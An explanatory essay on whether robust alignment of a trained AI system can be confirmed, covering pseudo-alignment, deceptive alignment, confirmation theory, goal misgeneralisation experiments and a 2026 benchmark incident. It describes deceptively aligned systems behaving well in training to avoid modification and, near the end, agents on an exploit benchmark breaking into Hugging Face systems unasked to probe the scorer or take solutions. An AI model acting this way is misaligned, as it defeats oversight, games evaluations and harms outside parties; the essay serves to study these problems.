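# Can robust alignment of a trained AI system be confirmed, or only inferred by ruling out the alternatives?

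## What robust alignment, pseudo-alignment and confirmation mean

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Robust alignment is a narrower idea that applies to a single trained system. A system is robustly aligned if the goal it acquired in training matches the objective its developers trained it on, and still matches in situations that training did not include. Can anyone confirm that a system has this property, or only infer it by ruling out the other goals that would explain its good behaviour? That depends partly on how training works and partly on what "confirm" means.

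Programmers build a modern machine learning system by choosing a criterion for scoring its behaviour, rather than by writing the system line by line. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters (in a neural network, a very large set of numbers) until the behaviour scores well. The criterion is called the base objective. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts in an environment and collects rewards, the base objective is usually the expected total reward.

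A trained system need not pursue any goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it well, not because it searches for ways to do so. But some trained systems may themselves search through possible plans or actions for the ones that do best by an internal criterion. This criterion is the learned goal, which the paper calls the mesa-objective, from the Greek for "below", because it sits one level below the learning algorithm's own objective.

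Nobody specifies the learned goal directly. The learning algorithm scores what the system does and changes the parameters so as to raise the score, so any goal can survive training if it leads to high-scoring behaviour on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues write the relation in two parts, on the simplifying assumption that the system finds the best course of action for its own goal:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{learned}}(\pi\mid\theta)\right]$$

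Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce, that is, the rule that leads from what the system observes to what it does. The base objective scores the policy. The learned goal generates the policy, and no term anywhere compares the two objectives with each other. If two systems have different goals but behave identically on the training data, they get identical scores. (The training procedure may still favour one of them for some other reason, such as simplicity, but the score does not.)

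Hubinger and colleagues offer biological evolution only as a loose analogy. Natural selection favors organisms that pass on more of their genes. It produced humans who care about food, company and mating, which were correlated with reproduction in the ancestral environment. Humans mostly do not care how common their genes are, and in a different environment some of them decide not to have children.

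### The definitions, and a maze with red doors

Under the 2019 definition, a system is robustly aligned if its learned goal robustly agrees with the base objective across distributions. A distribution is the range of situations a system meets and how often each one occurs. A system is pseudo-aligned if its learned goal agrees with the base objective on past training data but not robustly on possible future data, whether from testing, deployment or further training.

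Both definitions compare the learned goal with the base objective, not with what the developers wanted. For example, if developers rewarded a cleaning robot for the absence of visible dirt, a robot that swept everything under the carpet could be robustly aligned without doing what they intended. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the base objective and the developers' intention the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the learned goal and the base objective the inner alignment problem. Calling a system robustly aligned means only that the inner gap has been closed.

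Their toy example of pseudo-alignment is a maze. An agent learns by reinforcement to navigate mazes, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in the training mazes happen to be red. Suppose also that nothing else in those mazes is red. Then "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward at every step of training:

| Where the agent ends up | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
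|---|---|---|
| A red door | 1 | 1 |
| A blue door | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that is not a door | 0 | 1 |
| Neither a door nor anything red | 0 | 0 |

In training, the agent only ends up at a red door or at nothing of interest, and in those cases the scores match. The trained agent is then tested in a maze with blue doors and some red objects. If it reliably goes to the blue door, it has generalised on the base objective. If it reliably goes to the red objects, it was already pseudo-aligned in training, and this maze is a diverging case, meaning that the system competently pursues something other than the base objective.

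Hubinger and colleagues note that the agent might also fail to generalise at all. If it blunders into walls, that doesn't show that it has a different goal. The test maze should therefore contain red objects as well as blue doors. With nothing red in reach, an agent that seeks red things might just wander, which would be hard to tell from incompetence.

"It seeks red things" is a rival goal hypothesis, meaning a specific claim that the system pursues some goal other than the base objective and that this goal explains its good record. Finding the rival and building the test are harder in real cases than in the maze, mostly because nobody has noticed the equivalent of the doors all being red.

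### Three kinds of pseudo-alignment

Hubinger and colleagues sort pseudo-aligned systems into three kinds, according to why the wrong goal produced the right behaviour. They do not claim the classification is a complete theory, but it is a useful guide to where a divergence might appear.

In proxy alignment, the system has learned to pursue something that was correlated with the base objective in training. For example, a cleaning robot might learn the goal of sweeping dusty floors as many times as possible. It scores well in training because sweeping cleans the floor, but if it could scatter the dust back onto the floor, it would do so in order to sweep again. The causation can also run the other way. Another robot might learn the goal of getting as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner, which in training is easiest to do by cleaning the floor. When this robot finds a potted plant,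 it vacuums up the soil. Both robots do well in training because of a causal link between the proxy and the base objective, and they go wrong when that link breaks or a better way to achieve the proxy becomes available.

In approximate alignment, the learned goal is nearly the same function as the base objective, but the network cannot represent the base objective exactly, so some error remains. The 2019 paper describes this case only in abstract terms. An invented example is a cleaning robot that developers score using a laboratory measurement of every kind of dirt, but whose internal representation of "dirt" is slightly wrong for a few rare substances. The robot cleans properly almost everywhere. How much the remaining error matters depends on how often the robot encounters those substances and how bad it is to leave them on the floor.

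In suboptimality alignment, a system has a goal that should lead it to behave badly, but a defect in its reasoning makes it behave well. For example, a robot might have the learned goal of minimising the total amount of stuff in existence, and a model of the world that wrongly represents the dirt it cleans up as destroyed. It will be an excellent cleaner until its model improves. In a variant that Hubinger and colleagues think is more realistic, a system can reach its learned goal by a simple strategy or a complicated one, and only the simple one agrees with the base objective. The system behaves well until it has run long enough to find the complicated strategy. This is a problem for anyone relying on a test record, because the system's behaviour can diverge from the base objective as its reasoning improves, even if its surroundings stay the same.

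Deceptive alignment is a more troubling possibility. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines a deceptively aligned system as a pseudo-aligned one that has enough information about the base objective to seem fitter, by the standard of training, than it is. Such a system performs well in training to avoid being modified. Deceptive alignment is one example of a conditional rival, a hypothesis about the system's goal that matches the base objective under all tested conditions but departs from it under others.

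Hubinger and colleagues give a counting argument for expecting pseudo-alignment to be common. They argue that a training environment often does not contain enough information to distinguish the base objective from many other objectives. Each of those others is another way to be pseudo-aligned, so most of the goals that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. The count of goals seems right, but turning it into a probability requires assuming that training does not strongly favor the base objective over the alternatives, which the count does not establish. Hubinger and colleagues called their own work speculative.

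They also make a subtler argument that does not rest on counting. Suppose that in training a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the base objective rewards only the lit lamp. A careful human could work out from the data that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button, because it arrives when the lamp lights, ten seconds after the press. But a system that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so training cannot separate them, because it selects on output. A system may therefore not learn the base objective even when the data contain enough information to identify it.

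### Two senses of "confirm"

Suppose a developer reports that extensive testing "confirms" that a system is robustly aligned. "Confirm" has two technical senses, and philosophers have had to explain the difference repeatedly because capable people kept missing it.

In the weaker sense, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability. In the stronger sense, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis's probability, given the evidence, is above some threshold of at least one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Confirmation* (2013) calls these relevance and firmness, while other writers call them incremental and absolute confirmation. A threshold of one half would be far too low for a safety claim, and how high it should be depends on what happens if the claim is false.

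Evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis without making it probable. The encyclopedia article *Confirmation Theory* gives the example of a fair coin and the hypothesis that it will land heads on each of 1,000 tosses. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of the hypothesis doubles from $2^{-1000}$ to $2^{-999}$, but it is still tiny. Evidence can also lower the probability of a hypothesis and still leave it high. For example, a positive test for a very rare disease lowers the probability that the patient is healthy, but that probability may still be very high.

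*Confirmation Theory* points out that ordinary speech matches neither sense exactly. We would not say that the first toss confirmed the run of 1,000 heads, or that a positive test confirmed the patient's good health. Someone who hears that tests confirmed a system's alignment will probably think both that the tests made alignment more likely and that alignment is now likely, but the developer may have evidence only for the first.

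Bayes' rule connects the two senses, and its simplest form uses odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in words that amount to this:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before the evidence} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* uses the example of an imaginary disease that 20% of patients have, so the odds of sickness are 1:4. A test comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The positive result raises the probability of sickness from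 20% to 43%, but it doesn't establish that the patient is sick, even if that required only a probability above one half.

Two people who start from different odds will end at different odds, but they can agree on the likelihood ratio, so it is the natural thing to ask about a test result. If the ratio is 1, the evidence does not change the odds, however much of it there is. A long record of reaching red doors has a ratio of exactly 1 between the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red", provided both goals would make the agent equally good at reaching red doors.

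The denominator of the likelihood ratio is much harder to estimate for alignment than for a medical test. Doctors can sample healthy people and count how many test positive. But "not robustly aligned" covers every rival goal, including goals nobody has thought of, and there is no population to sample.

### The asymmetry

Robust alignment is a claim about agreement across environments, most of which no one has tried. One diverging case shows that the agreement was not robust, but no finite run of good behaviour proves that it is. The claim that all swans are white, a standard example in the philosophy of evidence, is similar. One black swan refutes it, while a white swan supports it, on most accounts, without any number of them entailing that the next one will be white.

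*Alignment Verifiability* puts the current form of the point in terms of tests for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), behavioural tests can detect concrete failures and put bounds on how well a system complies within the conditions tested. They do not measure its behaviour outside those conditions. The tests still have plenty of practical value, but they are not enough on their own to show that a system's alignment is robust.

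The same problem arises throughout science. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that many different hypotheses usually remain compatible with all the available information. Scientists have still managed to identify well-supported hypotheses, and the usual account is that they do so by comparing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Inductive Logic* centers on the idea that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. If every credible alternative turns out to be highly unlikely by comparison, the remaining hypothesis is very probably true, even if it looked implausible at the start. This method is called eliminative induction.

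To apply this principle to a trained system, an assessor lists the goals that would explain its good record, finds situations in which those goals would lead to different behaviour, and checks which goals fit what the system does. In the maze, one blue door and a few red objects are enough to test one rival goal. But the principle requires that *every* credible alternative do badly, and an assessor can test only the alternatives that somebody has thought of and that some available test can distinguish from the base objective. It remains open whether any evidence could support robust alignment without eliminating rivals.

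## Choosing the claim to test: agreement in every environment, or a bounded failure rate

A developer who calls a system robustly aligned could mean at least four different things. Evidence that amply supports one can be nearly worthless for another, so an assessor should find out which the developer means before looking at any test results.

The literal reading of the 2019 definition is exact agreement: in every environment, the learned goal scores things just as the base objective does. A weaker claim allows a tolerance, so that in every environment the two scores differ by no more than some stated amount. Both claims are universal, since they cover every environment, tested or not. A failure-rate claim drops the word "every". Here the developer names a distribution of situations, such as next year's customer requests, and asserts that the system will fail in fewer than, say, one in 10,000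 of them. Finally, the developer might claim a probability, for instance that the system is robustly aligned with 95% probability given all the evidence so far. (Both figures are invented.)

### What finite data can verify and refute

To deny that a system is robustly aligned is to claim that a diverging case exists. A tester can verify this claim by finding such a case, but cannot refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives Popper's example of a similar claim, "unicorns exist". Nobody can show that it is false, because failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't rule out unicorns elsewhere.

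Formal learning theory, which studies what questions a method could reliably answer as data accumulate, makes this precise. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, call a hypothesis verifiable if some method never asserts anything false and eventually settles on the hypothesis if, and only if, it is true. A hypothesis is refutable if its denial is verifiable. Their example is an observer watching an unknown computer program run. The hypothesis that the program will eventually halt is verifiable, since the observer only has to wait. Robust alignment is like the hypothesis that the program will never halt, which is not verifiable because at no moment has the observer seen enough.

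Their definitions assume that an inquirer who is diligent enough eventually receives every relevant piece of information, which is optimistic for a trained system. If a system would diverge only after gaining control of something that nobody would hand over for a test, an assessor can't verify the diverging case in advance either, even though it exists.

Genin and Kelly also define a weaker kind of success, in which a method may be wrong for a while as long as it ends up at the truth. Universal claims can meet this standard. To learn whether an endless sequence contains only zeros, one can assert that it does until something else appears. An assessor could likewise call a system aligned until a diverging case turns up, and would be right throughout if the system is aligned. But an assessor following this procedure calls the system aligned before running a single test, so the verdict isn't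 much help to someone deciding whether to deploy it.

Failure-rate claims are neither verifiable nor refutable in the strict sense. Genin and Kelly point out that a random sample is often logically compatible with every possible probability distribution. A system could pass 1,000 tests by luck even if it fails half the time, or fail its first test even if it fails only once in a million runs. A tester can, however, decide in advance how often to risk being wrong. In the statistical version of the definition, a hypothesis is verifiable if, for any error level, there is a family of tests that keeps the chance of declaring the hypothesis true when it is false at or below that level at every sample size. With the same tests, the chance of declaring the hypothesis true when it is true must approach 1 as the sample grows.

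Genin and Kelly prove that, under mild conditions, a hypothesis is verifiable in this sense exactly when its being true of one probability distribution means it is also true of every distribution close enough to that one. "The failure rate is below one in 1,000" meets this condition, because if a rate is below the bound, so are all rates close enough to it. "The failure rate is exactly zero" does not, because a nonzero rate can be arbitrarily close to zero. Data can refute this hypothesis but not verify it, just as they can refute but not verify the hypothesis that a coin's bias is exactly one half.

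Suppose a tester declares that any system that passes 1,000 tests never fails. A system that fails once in a million runs will pass all 1,000 with a probability of about 0.999, so the tester will almost always be wrong about that system. If the tester requires more clean runs, the same error will occur with systems that fail more rarely. Data can therefore only refute the claim that a failure rate is zero, but they can support the claim that it is low, at a stated error level.

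The error level must also cover repeated looks at the data, because a developer who checks the result after each batch of tests gets many chances to pass by luck. Genin and Kelly have a stricter definition of verifiability, in which the chances of error at all sample sizes must add up to no more than the error level, and the same hypotheses are verifiable under it. So a developer can check along the way, but needs a test designed for it. All these results assume that the tester draws cases at random from the distribution the developer named.

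### Can a clean record make perfection probable?

Data cannot verify that a system never fails, and in the oldest mathematical model of the question, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century, no clean record is long enough to make it very likely.

Laplace treated the success rate $\theta$ as unknown and assumed a uniform prior, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is then the average of $\theta^n$ over all those values, which is $1/(n+1)$. To get the probability that $m$ more successes follow, divide the probability of $n+m$ successes by the probability of $n$:

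$$P(m\text{ more successes}\mid n\text{ successes})=\frac{1/(n+m+1)}{1/(n+1)}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

Suppose a system has passed 1,000 tests. The probability that it passes the next one is 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999. The probability that it passes all of the next million is 1,001/1,001,001, or about 0.001. For any number $n$ of passed tests, the probability of passing all of the next $m$ goes to zero as $m$ grows without limit.

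A finite number of future cases is hardly better than an infinite one. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) shows that if $n$ of $N$ cases have been checked and all of them conformed, the probability that all $N$ conform is $(n+1)/(N+1)$, which is close to 1 only when most cases have been checked. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, had already noticed this in 1847. With 100 instances examined and 1,000 remaining, he calculated odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being like the first hundred. He thought this was "at variance with all our notions", and explained that people usually have reasons for expecting uniformity besides the run of instances.

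The problem comes from the uniform prior, which spreads probability over a continuum of success rates, so each single rate, including a rate of exactly 1, gets a probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a prior of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that every possible hypothesis must have a prior above zero, however unlikely it is.

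Under the uniform prior, successful tests can still support a bound on the failure rate. By a formula in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, the probability that the success rate is at least $1-\varepsilon$ after $n$ successes and no failures is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{n+1}$. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the probability that the system succeeds at least 99% of the time is about 99.996%, but the probability that it succeeds every time is still zero.

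Rudolf Carnap built this feature into a general system of inductive logic, in which the probability that the next observation will be of a given type depends only on the size of the sample and on how many observations of that type it contains. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) reports that a number of critics thought it a drawback that the system gave every universal law a probability of zero. In the 1960s and 1970s, Jaakko Hintikka and other philosophers showed how to avoid this by letting the prediction also depend on how many different types of outcome had appeared so far. While every outcome has been of one type, the law that all outcomes are of that type can have a positive probability. When a second type appears, the law has been shown false and its probability drops to zero.

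The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had proposed a simpler version in 1932. He gave the law a prior probability of one half and spread the other half uniformly over all success rates. If the law is true, $n$ successes in a row are certain, and if it is false, their probability is $1/(n+1)$. The likelihood ratio is therefore $n+1$, and the law ends up with a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 1,000 clean tests, that is about 0.999. The probability that the next million cases will be clean is also about 0.999, compared with 0.001 under Laplace's prior, and the difference is due entirely to the choice of prior.

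Hintikka's reply shows that universal laws need not have a probability of zero, but not that 0.999 is the right number for a trained system. That number depends on Haldane's stipulated prior of one half and on a likelihood ratio that varies with what one expects of imperfect systems. Wagenmakers and colleagues generalise the calculation with a parameter $\alpha$ that describes how close to perfect the imperfect alternatives are likely to be. The likelihood ratio becomes $n/\alpha+1$. With an invented value of $\alpha=1{,}000$, one expects an imperfect system to fail about once in 1,001 cases, and 1,000 clean tests only double the odds of perfection. In Haldane's version, where $\alpha=1$, the same tests multiply the odds by 1,001. Pseudo-aligned systems do well on the training data, so the larger value of $\alpha$ seems much more realistic, at least when the tests resemble the training.

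*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* proposes a principled way to decide which hypotheses get a positive prior. Each hypothesis gets a prior of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. A success rate of exactly 1 is very easy to specify, so it gets a substantial prior. But the simplicity of that number is no reason to think that a trained network will achieve it. Even for ordinary induction, Hutter (2009) admitted in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that arguments of this kind were probably not yet enough to convince the scientific world.

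A success rate of 1 is also weaker than exact agreement. If the rate is a long-run frequency, it can equal 1 despite exceptions, even infinitely many, as Wagenmakers and colleagues point out. For example, the share of primes among the whole numbers up to $N$ tends to zero as $N$ grows, although there are infinitely many primes. So knowing that a system's failure rate was zero would not show that it has no diverging cases.

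### Why exact agreement is usually the wrong thing to claim

A positive prior for a law only makes sense if the law might be true, and there is good reason to doubt that exact agreement can hold. A system that cannot represent the base objective exactly is at best approximately aligned, in the terms of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. This argument applies only to systems with that limitation. In a simple maze, a small network could presumably represent "1 for reaching a door, 0 otherwise" exactly.

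For many real training objectives, the condition probably holds or nearly holds. Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, a neural network that predicts how people would rate an answer. To agree with it exactly, the learned goal would have to reproduce all of its scores, including its quirks on inputs that nobody has tried. Even if the trained system had the capacity for this, training would do little to produce exact agreement, since tiny errors in the learned goal rarely change what the system does. For almost any network trained on such an objective, then, exact agreement is very likely false before any testing. A prior near zero is a reasonable opinion here, not a mathematical accident, so Hintikka's reply doesn't work for this claim.

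Agreement within a tolerance could well be true, and it is worth having. Suppose the two objectives never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in the score they give to any policy. Let $\pi_L$ be the policy that is best by the learned goal and $\pi_B$ the policy that is best by the base objective. Then:

$$O_{\text{base}}(\pi_L)\ \ge\ O_{\text{learned}}(\pi_L)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ O_{\text{learned}}(\pi_B)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ O_{\text{base}}(\pi_B)-2\varepsilon$$

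The outer steps use the tolerance, and the middle one holds because $\pi_L$ scores at least as high as any other policy on the learned goal. A system that pursues its learned goal perfectly therefore has a base score at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best possible.

This only works if the tolerance holds for *every* policy. If the objectives are merely close on average, the system may choose one of the policies on which they differ most, because an error that inflates a policy's score makes the system more likely to pick it. Since the claim must still cover every policy, data still can't verify it, but a tiny discrepancy no longer makes it false.

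### Can the two objectives agree at all?

The inequality above subtracts one objective from the other, which presupposes that they score the same things. *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, argues that they do not. It points out that the base objective is a criterion for choosing between systems, while the learned goal is a criterion that one system uses to choose between items in its own internal search. These items might be possible moves in a game of Go, or internal objects that correspond to moves in some way nobody has worked out. The two functions therefore have different domains. The post concludes that in general it makes no sense to speak of them as agreeing, and that robust alignment is at best an odd extreme case and at worst impossible.

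Several commenters suggested ways to make the comparison. One asked readers to imagine a robot that wants to turn the world into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each robot uses its preferences to search over its own actions, so by the post's argument they couldn't count as misaligned with each other. But they are plainly trying to push the same world in different directions. The commenter proposed describing each robot's preferences as a utility function (a numerical score) over states of the world.

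Another commenter compared the two objectives by how they score outputs. This approach assumes that the base objective is an average, over many tasks, of a score for the system's output on each task, as is common in training. It also assumes that there is some map from the items in the internal search to the outputs they lead to. The learned goal then gives each output the score of the best internal item that leads to it, or minus infinity if none does. Both objectives now score outputs, so one can measure the distance between them. One still has to choose a scale, since doubling every score in the learned goal changes the distance without changing any choice the system makes.

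A third proposal, which avoids the problem of scale, is to keep the system's search procedure, replace its learned goal with a different one, and check whether the base objective would score the resulting behaviour more highly. If it would, the original goal was not fully aligned. This assumes that the goal and the search procedure can be separated within the network, which the commenter acknowledged is questionable.

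Another, blunter reply used the example of a Q-table, which lists the expected future reward for each action in each state. If it is trained on a three-state environment until the numbers stop changing, in what sense has it not learned its base objective? This is a fair challenge to the word "impossible", but the example is very small. The table covers every state, so there are no unfamiliar situations in which it might diverge. It also does no internal search of the kind the post is about.

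The post seems right that the 2019 definition leaves out a step, but the comments show that the step is often possible. The equation in the 2019 paper in effect chooses one way of doing it, by writing both objectives as scores for a policy. The post allows that the formalisation may be at fault, and that one could define the comparison case by case. A developer who claims agreement should therefore tell assessors whether it concerns states of the world, outputs, or the base score that the system's behaviour earns.

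This objection does not apply to failure-rate claims, because they compare the system's behavior with the base objective and make no reference to a learned goal. Their weakness is that systems with different learned goals can have the same failure rate, as the door-seeker and the red-seeker can in the red-door mazes.

### Which claim suits which decision

| Decision | Claim to ask for | What could support it |
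|---|---|---|
| Routine use in familiar conditions, where people can correct mistakes | A failure rate below a bound, on a named distribution | Random samples from that distribution, at a stated error level |
| Use in changing conditions, or where one failure would be irreversible | Agreement within a tolerance, in every environment of a stated class | Elimination of rival goals, or a proof; a clean test record cannot verify it |
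| Weighing release against delay | The probability that the system agrees within a tolerance | A prior and a likelihood ratio, stated separately |
| Withdrawing or retraining a system | The existence of a diverging case | One case that other people can check |

If a system sorts 10,000 invoices a day and misfiles one of them, a clerk can fix the mistake, and nobody needs to know what goal the system is really pursuing. The same failure rate would be alarming in a system that could do something irreversible, because at 10,000 decisions a day the first failure would probably come within days. A bound on the failure rate also no longer applies if users start searching for inputs that make the system misbehave, because they have changed the distribution of inputs, even though the system is the same.

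Exact agreement does not appear in the table. It might suit a system small enough to check in every state, like the Q-table, but for a large network the claim is probably false. The same goes for a claim that robust alignment is highly probable, if "robust" means exact. The developer should include the tolerance in the probability claim and say what the probability was before the tests, so that a reader who started with a different probability can redo the calculation.

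## Reading a failure: what one diverging case proves

A robustly aligned system has no diverging cases, so a single one refutes a claim of robust alignment. But a tester sees only that the system did something that scores badly, and a wrong goal is just one possible explanation.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem. A hypothesis predicts an observation only with the help of other assumptions, such as that the instruments work. When the prediction fails, something in the bundle is false, but logic alone doesn't identify the culprit. For a test of alignment, the bundle looks roughly like this:

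$$(H\wedge A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_5)\Rightarrow E,\qquad \neg E,\qquad \therefore\ \neg H\vee\neg A_1\vee\dots\vee\neg A_5$$

$H$ is the claim that the system is robustly aligned, and $E$ is good behaviour in the test. The other assumptions are that the system was competent enough for the task and understood the situation, that the grader scored it correctly, that success was clearly defined, and that the behaviour was not a random slip.

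If the agent from the red-door maze walks past a blue door, that alone doesn't show that it is seeking red things. It may be unable to steer in the new maze, or it may not register a blue rectangle as a door. The grader's door detector might only work on red doors. The developers may never have decided whether blue doors count. Or the agent may sometimes pick a random action, as many reinforcement learning agents do.

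A tester can check the other assumptions, often with little effort, so the conclusion some people draw from Duhem's point, that nothing can ever be refuted, is too pessimistic here. Suppose (with invented figures) that a robustly aligned system would still fail a certain test 5% of the time, through clumsiness or grading errors, while a pseudo-aligned one would fail it 90% of the time. A failure then favours pseudo-alignment by a likelihood ratio of 18, and an assessor who started at even odds should lower the probability of robust alignment to about 5%. If checks exclude most of the innocent explanations, so that an aligned system would fail this way only 0.1% of the time, the ratio rises to 900 and the probability drops to about 0.1%.

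### Four checks, as applied to CoinRun

The standard worked example is CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past deadly obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so they vary a great deal, but the coin is always at the end.

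In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels of this kind, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The networks were small, and the experiment is now mostly of historical interest as evidence about AI systems, but it is still a good example of how to investigate a failure.

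A tester should first repeat the case. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents trained with different random seeds, so it was not a one-off error or a quirk of one training run.

The next thing to verify is competence. An agent that dies or gets stuck has failed in capability, while one that dodges every obstacle, misses the coin and reaches the end has failed in some other way. Langosco and colleagues also turned this distinction into a formal definition, which compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the system did:

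$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first expression averages over possible goals $R$, and the second over mechanical rules $d$ with no goal, where the $\eta$ terms are prior probabilities. If the system earns little reward and the goal-directed explanation makes its trajectories more probable on average, the failure counts as a goal failure. In a tiny grid world, a trajectory that headed for the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed system. The probability was about 0.07 for a trajectory that got stuck when the starting point moved. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals.

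Dodging obstacles competently doesn't prove that the agent understood the situation. Langosco and colleagues themselves suggest that such an agent might not recognise the coin outside its usual place. If so, it's unclear whether the agent has the wrong goal or has the right goal but perceives poorly. Another of their experiments mixes the two problems. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, as if keys were the goal. But occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect keys it already had, which were shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

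The tester should then vary one feature at a time. Moving the coin showed that the agent was not heading for it, but the end of a level is both the rightmost point and where the wall is. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, which favours "move right" over "move to the wall".

Varying features can also show that nobody has defined success. In one maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those where the red line was in the way. Neither object is a yellow line, so the training reward doesn't settle which choice is right. Langosco and colleagues call choosing the gem a failure only if the agent is meant to collect lines.

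Finally, the tester should look for a consistent alternative target. A system that keeps heading for the same wrong thing is much more likely to be pursuing it than one that goes wrong in a different direction each time, which is probably confused. But a single agent may have more than one target. The CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose its moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the end wall, with or without a coin in sight, but the actor ran straight through the wall.

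The target that a system's behaviour suggests is also distinct from its learned goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls the former the behavioural objective, and points out that arguably even a brick has one. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not show an internal search for ways to achieve a goal. So CoinRun refutes the claim that the agent's behaviour robustly follows the base objective, but concluding that its learned goal is wrong also requires assuming that it has one. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system usually doesn't need that assumption, because the behaviour is bad enough on its own.

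### Changing where the coin appears

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level could handle coins placed anywhere.

The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other tasks, though. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese. At first the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and then they let it appear in a larger and larger region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

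A later experiment shows that successes in such a test also need careful reading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's success rate is weak evidence of partial alignment. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it. Langosco and colleagues had used a similar control, estimating how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. Without such a baseline, a success rate on a diverging test is nearly impossible to interpret.

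*CoinRun* also reports a fix that required no change to the training levels. Its modified agent kept learning on the test levels, without reward information from them, and generalised to the coin.

### What were the agents after in July 2026?

Much about an AI system's failure can remain in dispute, even though today's systems can write out their reasoning, which should make their failures easier to interpret. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark where the task is to exploit known software vulnerabilities. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to.

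OpenAI (2026) first said that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". On this reading, the models were stealing the answers. That seemed to fit Hugging Face's account, reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that the only customer assets accessed were challenge solutions stored in five datasets.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI and reached a different view. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The investigators had an AI system label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it picked one main motive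 for each agent, it chose understanding or accessing the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

These percentages are weak evidence. METR warned that the two motives were often ambiguous and that it had not had time to inspect the labels in detail. Its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. Investigators' conclusions also depend on the assumption that their own graders are right.

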